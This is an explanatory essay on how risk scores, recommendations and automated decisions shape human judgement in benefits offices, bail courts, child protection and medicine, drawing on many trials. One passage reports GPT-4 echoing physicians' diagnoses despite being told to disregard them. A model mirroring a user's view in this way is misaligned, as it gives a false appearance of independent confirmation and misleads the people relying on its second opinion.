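Less information can help because people often react too weakly or too strongly to a probability. A caseworker who distrusts the model might refuse a claim at 0.97 but pay one at 0.83, even though the office's costs favour refusing both. If the screen shows only "above 0.8" for each, she can't treat them differently, and she will probably refuse both because she would refuse most claims with that label. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cut-off is roughly the point at which someone relying on the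 model alone would change their decision. The formula above puts that point at 0.5 in their experiment, where the two mistakes cost the same, and at 0.8 in the benefits office.

A score with that cut-off is therefore very close to a recommendation. The loan specialists kept the final decision, but they became more accurate largely because their choices moved towards those the score implied. That was desirable in the experiment because their own reading of an application did not help predict repayment beyond what the score already predicted. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that such settings are becoming more common as models use more of the available data.

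The cleaner's case is different, because the caseworker may find evidence that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose a letter like the sister's is ten times as likely in an eligible person's file as in an ineligible person's, whatever the score. If the model put the probability of ineligibility at 0.85, the letter would reduce it to about 0.36, and the caseworker should pay. If the model put it at 0.99, the letter would reduce it only to about 0.91, and she should refuse. If the screen shows only "above 0.8", she can't tell whether to pay or refuse. Coarse scores are a good idea for staff who have only the model's inputs, but staff with further evidence will make worse decisions without the exact score.

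Dreyfuss and Hoong also predict that accuracy would rise by another 2.5 points if each specialist had a personal cut-off based on their past decisions. The cut-off would change for about 45% of the specialists. In a benefits office, two caseworkers could then see different labels on the same claim, which would be hard to justify to the claimant.

### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Supporters of such tools expected them to reduce incarceration without increasing crime, and critics expected them to worsen racial disparities. Stevenson pointed out in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that there was almost no evidence about what happened once judges had the tools.

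In Kentucky, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points had judges followed the recommendations that came with the scores, according to figures from the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation. Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of the four-point gain had disappeared by 2016, after changes in the law gave judges more room to ignore the recommendations. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, also departed from release recommendations, up to 66% of the time.

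These systems gave judges a recommendation as well as a score, so their results don't show what a score does alone. The economist Albright separated the two by studying Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions judges received did not. Albright found that the recommendations had an effect of their own. This is good evidence that adding a proposed action to a score takes some control away from the person reading it, even when that person is free to disagree.

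### Trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Comparing courts before and after a reform can mislead, since other things change too. In 2017, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab began a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. According to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), staff printed the PSA report for cases with even docket numbers and withheld it for odd ones. The report included a bail recommendation, which a local formula derived from the scores. One court commissioner handled most of the hearings, so the results depend heavily on that person's habits.

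Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. They counted a decision as correct if it imposed cash bail on someone who would otherwise have offended or missed court, or released someone who wouldn't have. Nobody knows what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer released people offend in one group, the commissioner must have imposed bail on more of those who would have offended. This shows the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total number in either.

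Without the PSA, the commissioner's decisions differed from its recommendations in about 30% of cases. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. So would following Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta that the researchers gave the same information, though Llama 3 is now old and its result is weak evidence about current models.

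Whether the commissioner's decisions were clearly better than the PSA's depends on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. When the outcome was missing a court date, the commissioner's decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a different pattern in another US bail system, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and the other 10% did better.

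Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results of the whole Dane County trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the tool moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% were released without cash bail when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were later arrested or cited for a new offence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Time in jail, missed court dates and measures of racial fairness didn't change detectably either.

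Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that defendants with high and low scores behaved much more alike than the designers of the PSA had expected, so the scores contained little information. The second is that bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, imposing bail on another 13 of every 100 defendants would, on average, change the behaviour of fewer than one of them, and even a perfect risk score would have had little effect on crime. A Dane County memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA report from January 2020, four years before the final results.

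The latest analysis, by Imai and colleagues, uses 9,855 cases from a similar trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, so it is more plausible that they could compare similar cases. In Dane County the PSA's recommendations had been harsher than the commissioner's decisions, but in Utah they were far more lenient than the judges' decisions. Without the PSA, judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail, and with it they released about 24%.

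Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm is assigned to cash bail. When Imai and colleagues set that harm high, decisions made with the PSA were generally better, but for many other combinations of harms the result was ambiguous. Judges who disagree about how harmful it is to jail someone unnecessarily can read the same trial differently, so a court can't settle the matter by asking whether the tool "works".

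The two trials also show how thresholds work in a real system. The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning them into recommendations, based on local policies and values. The defendants and judges also differed, so the formulas can't explain the whole contrast between Wisconsin and Utah.

### Child-protection hotlines

Results from child protection are more encouraging. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for calls that report suspected abuse or neglect. Call screeners decide whether the county should investigate, and the tool uses county records to give them a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The prediction target is again a problem, because removal is a decision by officials and doesn't count harm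 they never notice.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool calculate some inputs wrongly and show screeners scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown. It found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, the same kind of independent evidence that a caseworker has when she reads the sister's letter.

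The screeners also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), if the county had followed the Allegheny score alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by about 20 percentage points. With the screeners' actual decisions, the rates differed by about 9 points.

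Neither study shows whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills tested this in a randomised trial at another US child-protection agency, where staff saw a risk score for some families and not for others. In the first version of their results, *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), access to the tool reduced hospital visits for child injuries by 32% and narrowed racial disparities in the agency's contact with families. Staff with the tool investigated more of the children it rated low-risk and fewer of those it rated high-risk, so the improvement can't have come from following the score. Grimon and Mills suggest, based on notes of staff discussions, that the score let staff concentrate on details of the allegation, which the model didn't use. The notes can't prove that, and this is one trial at one agency, but it is the strongest evidence here that a score can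 improve outcomes while people keep making the decisions.

### When a score decides in practice

The child-protection staff had information that the model lacked, and time to discuss it. People who use a score are most likely to keep control of the decision under those conditions. An office can check whether its caseworkers have control by comparing claims with the same score. If some are paid and others refused, and the difference depends on what is in the files, the caseworkers are using their own judgement. In Dane County, defendants who scored 5 got different decisions, so the commissioner clearly had control. The trial found no better outcomes, so this kind of control does not guarantee good decisions.

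A score in effect determines the decision when nearly every case above some number ends the same way whatever the file contains, as with the German credit score in the SCHUFA case. An office can cause this without changing the score. In Allegheny County, the highest scores triggered an investigation by default unless a supervisor agreed to an exception. A manager who asks caseworkers to explain every payment made on a score above 0.8 could have the same effect.

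Scores can also determine outcomes by directing attention. Suppose the benefits office has time to read only 130 files a month, and its caseworkers start with the highest scores. They read every file scored 0.3 or above and judge it carefully, and the office pays the other 870 claims unread. The caseworkers make their own decisions on the files they read, but the model's scores determine the outcome of the other 87% of claims. This may be sensible given the harm the office assigns to each error, because paying the 20 ineligible people among the 870 causes only 20 units of harm. But this holds only while the low scores are accurate, and caseworkers who never open those files won't notice if the scores become inaccurate.

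## Systems that recommend

A recommendation combines a model's score with a threshold someone has set, and the caseworker sees only the result. For the cleaner's claim, the screen shows the word "refuse", but not the model's estimate or the office's view of how bad each mistake would be.

The caseworker might reject the advice because she has found the sister's letter and thinks the model has the facts wrong. She might also agree with the model's estimate but consider a wrong refusal worse than the office does. If she saw the score, she could tell whether she disagreed with the estimate or with the office's values. The "reject" button records both kinds of disagreement the same way. An office that retrained its model on rejected advice could therefore make accurate estimates worse because some caseworkers objected to the threshold.

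Specialists have a different complaint, according to Sivaraman and colleagues: models tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where trained staff need little help. The researchers also report that, despite good results in technical tests, no hospital has adopted the existing systems that recommend sepsis treatments, partly because the advice doesn't fit how doctors already make these decisions.

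### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the model when the person's own judgement, properly used, would have been right. A caseworker over-relies if they accept "refuse" without looking, when they would have found the sister's letter if they had looked. Automation bias is a common cause. Under-reliance means going against the model when following it would have been right, for example by paying a claimant whose undeclared wages the model had correctly detected.

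One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint on how people reason with chatbots, cites a 2015 finding that people often use an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake. It also cites a 2019 finding that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks. Both findings can apply in the same office. A caseworker who watched the model reject a genuine claimant last week may now ignore it, while a colleague who has never seen it fail accepts all its recommendations.

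People also differ in how readily they ask for help. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 485 people answered seven reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot on six of them. The chatbot answered some questions wrongly, chosen at random. Of the participants, 170 consulted it at most once. Without time pressure, this group got about 52% of the answers right, with no detectable difference between questions where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. The people who consulted it more often got 80% right when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

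The average for these two groups would be moderate reliance, which describes neither. Telling all staff to trust the model more would help those who ignore good advice but harm those who already follow bad advice. Staff need to get better at telling which advice is wrong, and a general change in trust doesn't improve that skill.

### Why following advice is the safe choice

A recommendation also acts as a default, because people usually have to explain why they departed from it but rarely why they followed it. This can lead a caseworker to over-rely on the recommendation even after reading the file carefully and judging it correctly.

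Suppose a wrong refusal that followed the model's advice costs the caseworker one unit of personal trouble, because she can point to the advice. A wrong payment that went against it costs her four units, because the decision was visibly hers, and writing a justification costs 0.2 units whatever happens. Let p be the probability that the claimant is ineligible. Following the advice to refuse then costs her 1 − p on average, and departing from it costs 4p + 0.2. Departing is cheaper for her only if

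4p + 0.2 < 1 − p, or p < 0.16.

The office wants her to pay whenever p, the probability that the claimant is ineligible, is below 0.8. After reading the sister's letter, she puts that probability at about 0.36 for the cleaner. The office clearly stands to lose less if she pays the claim, but she herself stands to lose less if she refuses it.

Training her to think harder wouldn't change this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring a written reason for following the advice as well as for rejecting it, but that would raise her cut-off only from 0.16 to 0.2, because most of the difference comes from blame. These numbers are invented, and the incentives could be reversed in an office where complaints about wrong refusals reach the individual caseworker. But a manager who finds that staff follow bad advice should check what happens to those who reject it before concluding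 that the staff are careless.

### Ways to present a recommendation

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing when the advice appears, or by removing the verdict from it.

| Arrangement | What happens to the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|
| Model first | The caseworker sees "refuse", reads the file and decides |
| Person first | The caseworker reads the file and records a decision, then sees the advice and confirms or changes it |
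| On request | The caseworker reads the file, asks for advice if she wants it, and decides |
| Forced wait | The caseworker has the file, but the advice appears only after a delay |
| Arguments without a verdict | The caseworker sees the evidence for and against paying and for and against refusing, and decides |
| Displaced | The caseworker decides without seeing any advice. If the model disagrees, a second caseworker decides |

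The usual argument for having people answer before they see the model's advice is that they will otherwise anchor on it. The argument for showing the advice first is that people who have already committed to an answer may ignore good advice.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed written cases based on real patients. The researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's and comment on the differences. Two physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

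Physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when they went first. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16).

Physicians who used only conventional resources, such as medical databases, scored 75%. This score comes from the person-first group's answers before they saw the model's, so some of that group's seven-point gain may have come from taking a second look. After seeing the model's advice, physicians in this group improved their score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

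The trial also showed that when the person answers first, the model can anchor on that answer, a problem designers could easily miss. In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% when it was given the physician's answers and told to disregard them. A physician might mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion. An office can avoid the problem by having the software withhold the person's answer from the model.

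### Displaced collaboration

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared more arrangements across four medical tasks. The participants were mostly specialists or trainees, and in at least two of the tasks the "AI" was a simulation with a fixed accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Model first | Person first | Displaced |
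|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 87 |
| Heart rhythms on electrocardiograms | 54 | 70 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79 | 78 | Not tested | 88 | 89 |
| Bowel disease on endoscopy videos | 77 | 82 | Not tested | 80 | 85 |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four tasks, though its lead on the X-rays was not statistically significant. The researchers simulated displacement from recorded answers instead of having doctors work this way. They compared one doctor's unaided answer with the model's and used another doctor's unaided answer whenever the two disagreed.

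Displacement works like a majority vote between the model and two doctors. If their errors in the MRI task were independent, the first doctor and the model would both be right in about 61% of cases. In another 15%, the first doctor would be wrong, but the model and the second doctor would be right. In about 12%, the model would be wrong, but both doctors would be right. These add up to the observed accuracy of 87%, within rounding.

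The same arithmetic explains the poor result for electrocardiograms. Participants were right only 54% of the time, so a second opinion from another participant was little better than chance, and the model would have done better alone. In the endoscopy task, the formula predicted 89% but the simulation reached only 85%, perhaps because doctors tend to find the same cases difficult.

Displacement would take less staff time than person first in the MRI task. Doctors and the model agreed on 68% of scans, so displacement would need about 132 human judgements per 100 scans. Person first would need 200, because the doctor decides twice on each scan.

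Despite its reputation, the person-first order did worse than the model-first order in both tasks where Cabitza and colleagues compared them directly. In the MRI task, the radiologists agreed with the model on 68% of scans both before and after seeing its advice. They gained almost nothing from a model that was slightly better than they were, which looks like under-reliance. The electrocardiogram comparison is weaker evidence because it used two separate groups, and nobody measured how well the model-first group did unaided.

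Showing people the model's recommendation before they form their own judgment has an advantage in any test where the model is usually right, because following it is then usually correct. A hospital that worries mainly about rare, serious model errors might prefer to have people make their own judgment first, even if that lowers average accuracy.

### Forced reflection and advice on request

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw suggestions and explanations straight away.

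Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An office that chose its software by staff preference would probably pick a version that led to more over-reliance.

Giving advice only on request does not always make people think. In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 participants could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked while answering questions that had a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. When consulted, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

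In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. They then followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they weren't. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

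Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' maths work, uses the same distinction to explain why generative AI reduced how much students retained but calculators had not.

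Surrender is harder to measure than to define. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they gave that answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But the wrong answer was also the tempting one that many people give without help, so some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If the wrong answers affected only people who consulted the chatbot, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the questions they asked about.

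Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be sensible when the system is better than the person. Their participants didn't know the chatbot was rigged, and most people's experience with chatbots would lead them to expect it to solve a short puzzle. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't reliably notice a fluent wrong answer, but weaker evidence that they have stopped thinking.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still got only 46% of questions right, compared with 64% on a question where they had no chatbot. A benefits office would find it hard to provide even this much incentive and feedback, because caseworkers may wait months to learn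 that a decision was wrong, if they ever do.

Advice may also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In the benefits office, "I don't know" is often the best answer because it leads the caseworker to phone the claimant.

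### Arguments without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that systems stop making recommendations and instead help people test their own hypotheses, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. The caseworker might consider whether the cleaner has undeclared wages or the deposit is a repaid loan, and the system would show the evidence for and against each possibility. Because the system gives no verdict, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

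This is closer to how experts work, and it could make the sister's letter more visible because the letter is the main evidence for one of the hypotheses. The model still influences the decision, though, because it selects the evidence, and a list with five points against the cleaner and one in her favour looks like advice to refuse. The design also takes more time than a one-word recommendation, so a caseworker with 1,000 claims may just count the points.

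Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2024. People made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they saw a recommendation, and they relied less on the model when it was wrong. Under-reliance rose slightly, probably because people no longer saw a recommendation that was usually right.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of a related design in medicine. The system sets out several treatments, the conditions under which each is suitable, and what to do if a test result changes the assessment. In one example, for a patient with a suspected recurrence of cancer and badly damaged lungs, it listed conservative radiotherapy, a more intensive option that depended on further tests, and palliative care as a fallback.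 It ranked the conservative option first, so it didn't fully withhold a verdict.

The trial collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians. An expert panel had listed what a good plan for each case should cover, and graders scored the plans from 0 to 100 against that list. Plans averaged 53 when physicians had no help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with the system. Since the search tool used the same medical sources, the system's five-point advantage over it probably came from how the system organised the material.

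These scores measure how fully a plan covered the panel's requirements, and nobody has tested whether patients would do better. Some of the researchers also work for the company behind the system. The plans the system wrote alone were shorter but scored about 19 points higher than the average plan by physicians who had its help. Physicians may have reasonably left out items they considered obvious. But if the missing items mattered, physicians left much of the model's advantage unused, even with a design meant to support their reasoning.

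### Are people and models better together?

Physicians in that trial did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern on average in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model.

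The result depended strongly on whether people or the model performed better alone. If people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the model was better, the combination did worse than the model by 0.54. In one set of experiments in the review, a model classified birds from photographs with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. The same kind of system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached only 69%.

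Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the model is wrong. This fits the fact that a reviewer improves on a model only if more than half of their overrides are right. Someone who is right 55% of the time will find that difficult when the model is right 73% of the time, unless they happen to be right in the cases the model gets wrong.

These experiments predate most current models and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. Only three experiments divided the work into parts beforehand and assigned each part to either the person or the model. Their average result was slightly positive but statistically inconclusive. The review's evidence is therefore mostly about accepting or rejecting advice,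 with very little on other ways to divide a decision.

Later results are mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 82% or 85% with the model, while the model alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The gap was not statistically significant. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from giving physicians an ordinary chatbot. The later system's added structure may therefore have helped, though the physicians who used it also had more experience with chatbots. In each of the four tasks that Cabitza and colleagues studied, at least one arrangement beat both the people and the model. The model alone was better than the people in three of those tasks, so Vaccaro's pattern has exceptions.

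A hospital therefore has to test the whole arrangement. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, gives similar advice and warns that physicians' supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. But in these studies, the model alone did well on written cases that already contained the relevant facts. In a clinic or benefits office, someone has to find those facts first, and the model can't use information it isn't given, such as the sister's letter.

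### Do explanations help?

Many recommending systems give reasons for their advice so that people can notice when the reasons are bad. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference on average.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The model's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

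In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people look for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's advice. Explanations did help when the maze was hard and they made the suggested route easy to check, and people then followed wrong advice less often. Explanations that took a lot of effort to understand helped less. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

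*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues more generally that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. Someone can trace a suggested route through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but no explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will miss a court date. This could account for the average of about zero in Vaccaro's review, because most explanations in such experiments describe what influenced the model without making the answer easier to check.

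The cleaner's case suggests a further limit. If the system explains its advice by citing an undeclared deposit and linking to the bank statement, the caseworker can check this in seconds and will find that it is true. The refusal is still wrong, because the explanation leaves out why the sister sent the money. Checking one fact so easily could even make the caseworker more confident in the wrong decision. A list of the documents that the model didn't use would help her more, because it would send her to page 31. All this assumes that the stated reason produced the advice.

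### Advice from general-purpose assistants

When a caseworker asks a chat assistant "So should I refuse?", nobody in the office has set a threshold for refusal. The assistant's answer relies on an estimate of the facts and some weighing of the consequences, but doesn't show either. The closest thing to a policy is the developer's rules for how the assistant gives opinions.

OpenAI publishes its rules for the assistant in the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told the assistant to have no agenda of its own, take an objective point of view by default, and describe the significant positions on contested questions fairly. It also told the assistant not to flatter users or change its stance merely to agree with them.

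Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and give its honest assessment even when it is unwelcome. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. Some reliance is acceptable as long as the person would endorse it on reflection, as may be the case for a programmer who wants working code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

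Neither document rules out a recommendation to refuse the cleaner's claim. Both allow direct advice, and respect for autonomy applies mainly to the user, here the caseworker. The cleaner has more at stake but isn't part of the conversation. Under both documents, the model should also consider harm to other people, but this guidance is much less specific than an office's own weights for the two mistakes. An office that wants those weights applied has to put them in the assistant's instructions and test whether they change the advice.

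The rules also describe what developers intend, and a model may behave differently. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 echoed physicians' diagnoses despite an explicit instruction to ignore them. Newer models may do this less, but a caseworker who writes "I'm inclined to refuse, do you agree?" still risks getting her own opinion back. She can reduce that risk by pasting in the file without her view and asking for the evidence on each side before she asks for advice.

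## Systems that decide some or all cases

When a system decides claims itself, a caseworker sees a claim only if the office has arranged for human review. How much control people keep depends on which claims the model may decide and what happens to claimants after it rejects their claims.

### Full automation, selective automation and screening out

Under full automation, the model decides all 1,000 claims a month, and under selective automation it decides only some of them. In screening out, a program applies entry criteria before the official decision begins, and nobody looks at the cases that fail them. This is harder to recognise as automated decision-making because organisations tend to think of it as administration.

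*When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (Strydom, 2026) discusses an assistant that takes enquiries for law firms. The assistant's vendor claimed that it applies a firm's criteria for clients but doesn't decide whether anyone has a legal case. Strydom, who advises New Zealand employers, imagines a caller who lost their job 80 days ago in New Zealand, where employees have 90 days to raise most such grievances. The assistant replies that the caller is "not a fit", no lawyer sees the enquiry, and the time limit passes ten days later. For the caller, the result is the same as if a lawyer had turned the case down. The article is a consultancy's blog post, but its reasoning holds for any filter of this kind.

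A lawyer who takes on a hopeless case will soon notice, but probably nobody will notice if the assistant rejects a good one, just as a manager who approves a shortlist sees only the names on it. Strydom therefore wants any enquiry that contains certain triggers, such as a mention of a dismissal or a deadline, to go to a person regardless of the assistant's assessment. Strydom also wants people to check a sample of the rejections.

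Filters do less damage when the automatic decision is the one the person wants. When the benefits office pays its 870 lowest-scoring claims unread, for example, it refuses none of those claimants. In medicine, the safer arrangement depends on the patient's risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis which concluded that AI works best as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients, where it prevents unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, it works better as a second opinion after a specialist, where it reduces missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, the best choice was not to use AI.

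An office that automates every decision still chooses what the model predicts, how heavily each kind of mistake counts, the score at which the model refuses a claim, which kinds of claim it decides, and how claimants can appeal. All but the last affect thousands of people at a time, and staff cannot use them to take account of a single letter in one claimant's file. Only an appeal can do that, and the claimant has to know that she can appeal, work out what went wrong and write back in time. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, at least nine in ten of those mistakes stand, and the small number of successful appeals makes the model seem accurate. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices and left them to prove the calculation wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions of this kind.

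### Learning to defer

The simplest way to divide claims between a model and caseworkers is to set two thresholds on the model's score. The model pays claims that score below the lower threshold, refuses those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a caseworker. The best thresholds depend on how good the caseworkers are.

Suppose they wrongly refuse 5% of eligible people and wrongly pay 20% of ineligible ones. If p is again the probability that a claim is ineligible, the expected harm when a caseworker decides it is

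(1 − p) × 0.05 × 4 + p × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

With these error rates, the harm is the same at every score. As before, paying has an expected harm of p and refusing 4 × (1 − p). The model should therefore pay below 0.2 and refuse from 0.95 upwards, and the cleaner's claim, at 0.85, should go to a caseworker. For the 1,000 claims whose scores appear above, the results are:

| Who decides | Files that caseworkers read | Expected harm |
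|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 1,000 | 200 |
| The model decides everything, refusing above 0.8 | 0 | 80 |
| The model pays below 0.2 and refuses from 0.95, and caseworkers decide the rest | 110 | 46 |

Computer scientists call this approach rejection learning. It applies the same penalty whenever the model passes on a case, which is only right if people do equally well on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the decision to pass depends on how well the person would do on that case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a type of skin cancer without pigment and its predictions for those patients are uncertain, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against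 some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated decision-makers and found that it could make the combined system more accurate and fairer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system. It has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule for a case with features x is to defer when

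P(the expert is right, given x) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right, given x).

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program gives every answer, including "defer", a probability q, and chooses the highest. It learns from past cases for which both the truth and the expert's answer are available, by minimising the sum over those cases of

−log q(true answer) − e × log q(defer),

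where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, so training pushes the program towards the true answer. When the expert was right, training rewards both the true answer and deferring, and whichever proves more reliable over many similar cases wins. They prove that, with a flexible enough model and enough data, this leads to the rule above.

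Training the classifier and the rejector together matters most when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases and an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. Trained with the rejector, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The classifier may then do poorly on the cases left to the expert, so an office that used this method and later cut its staff could not safely let the classifier decide everything.

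An office can also pass only part of a case to a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, had a language model assess all ten, and added human assessments of only a few. On about 3,400 conference papers, this predicted the final review scores about as well as full human review while using 20–30% of the human information. They treated the human assessments as correct, so the test can't show whether the model was ever the better judge. In the benefits office, a caseworker might only have to decide whether the deposit in the cleaner's claim was income. That would take less time than reviewing the whole file, provided the model had picked the right question.

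### How deferral changes people's work

These calculations assume that caseworkers' accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy falls. It beat ordinary deferral in tests with simulated experts. A benefits office would struggle to use it because feedback on caseworkers' decisions comes too late.

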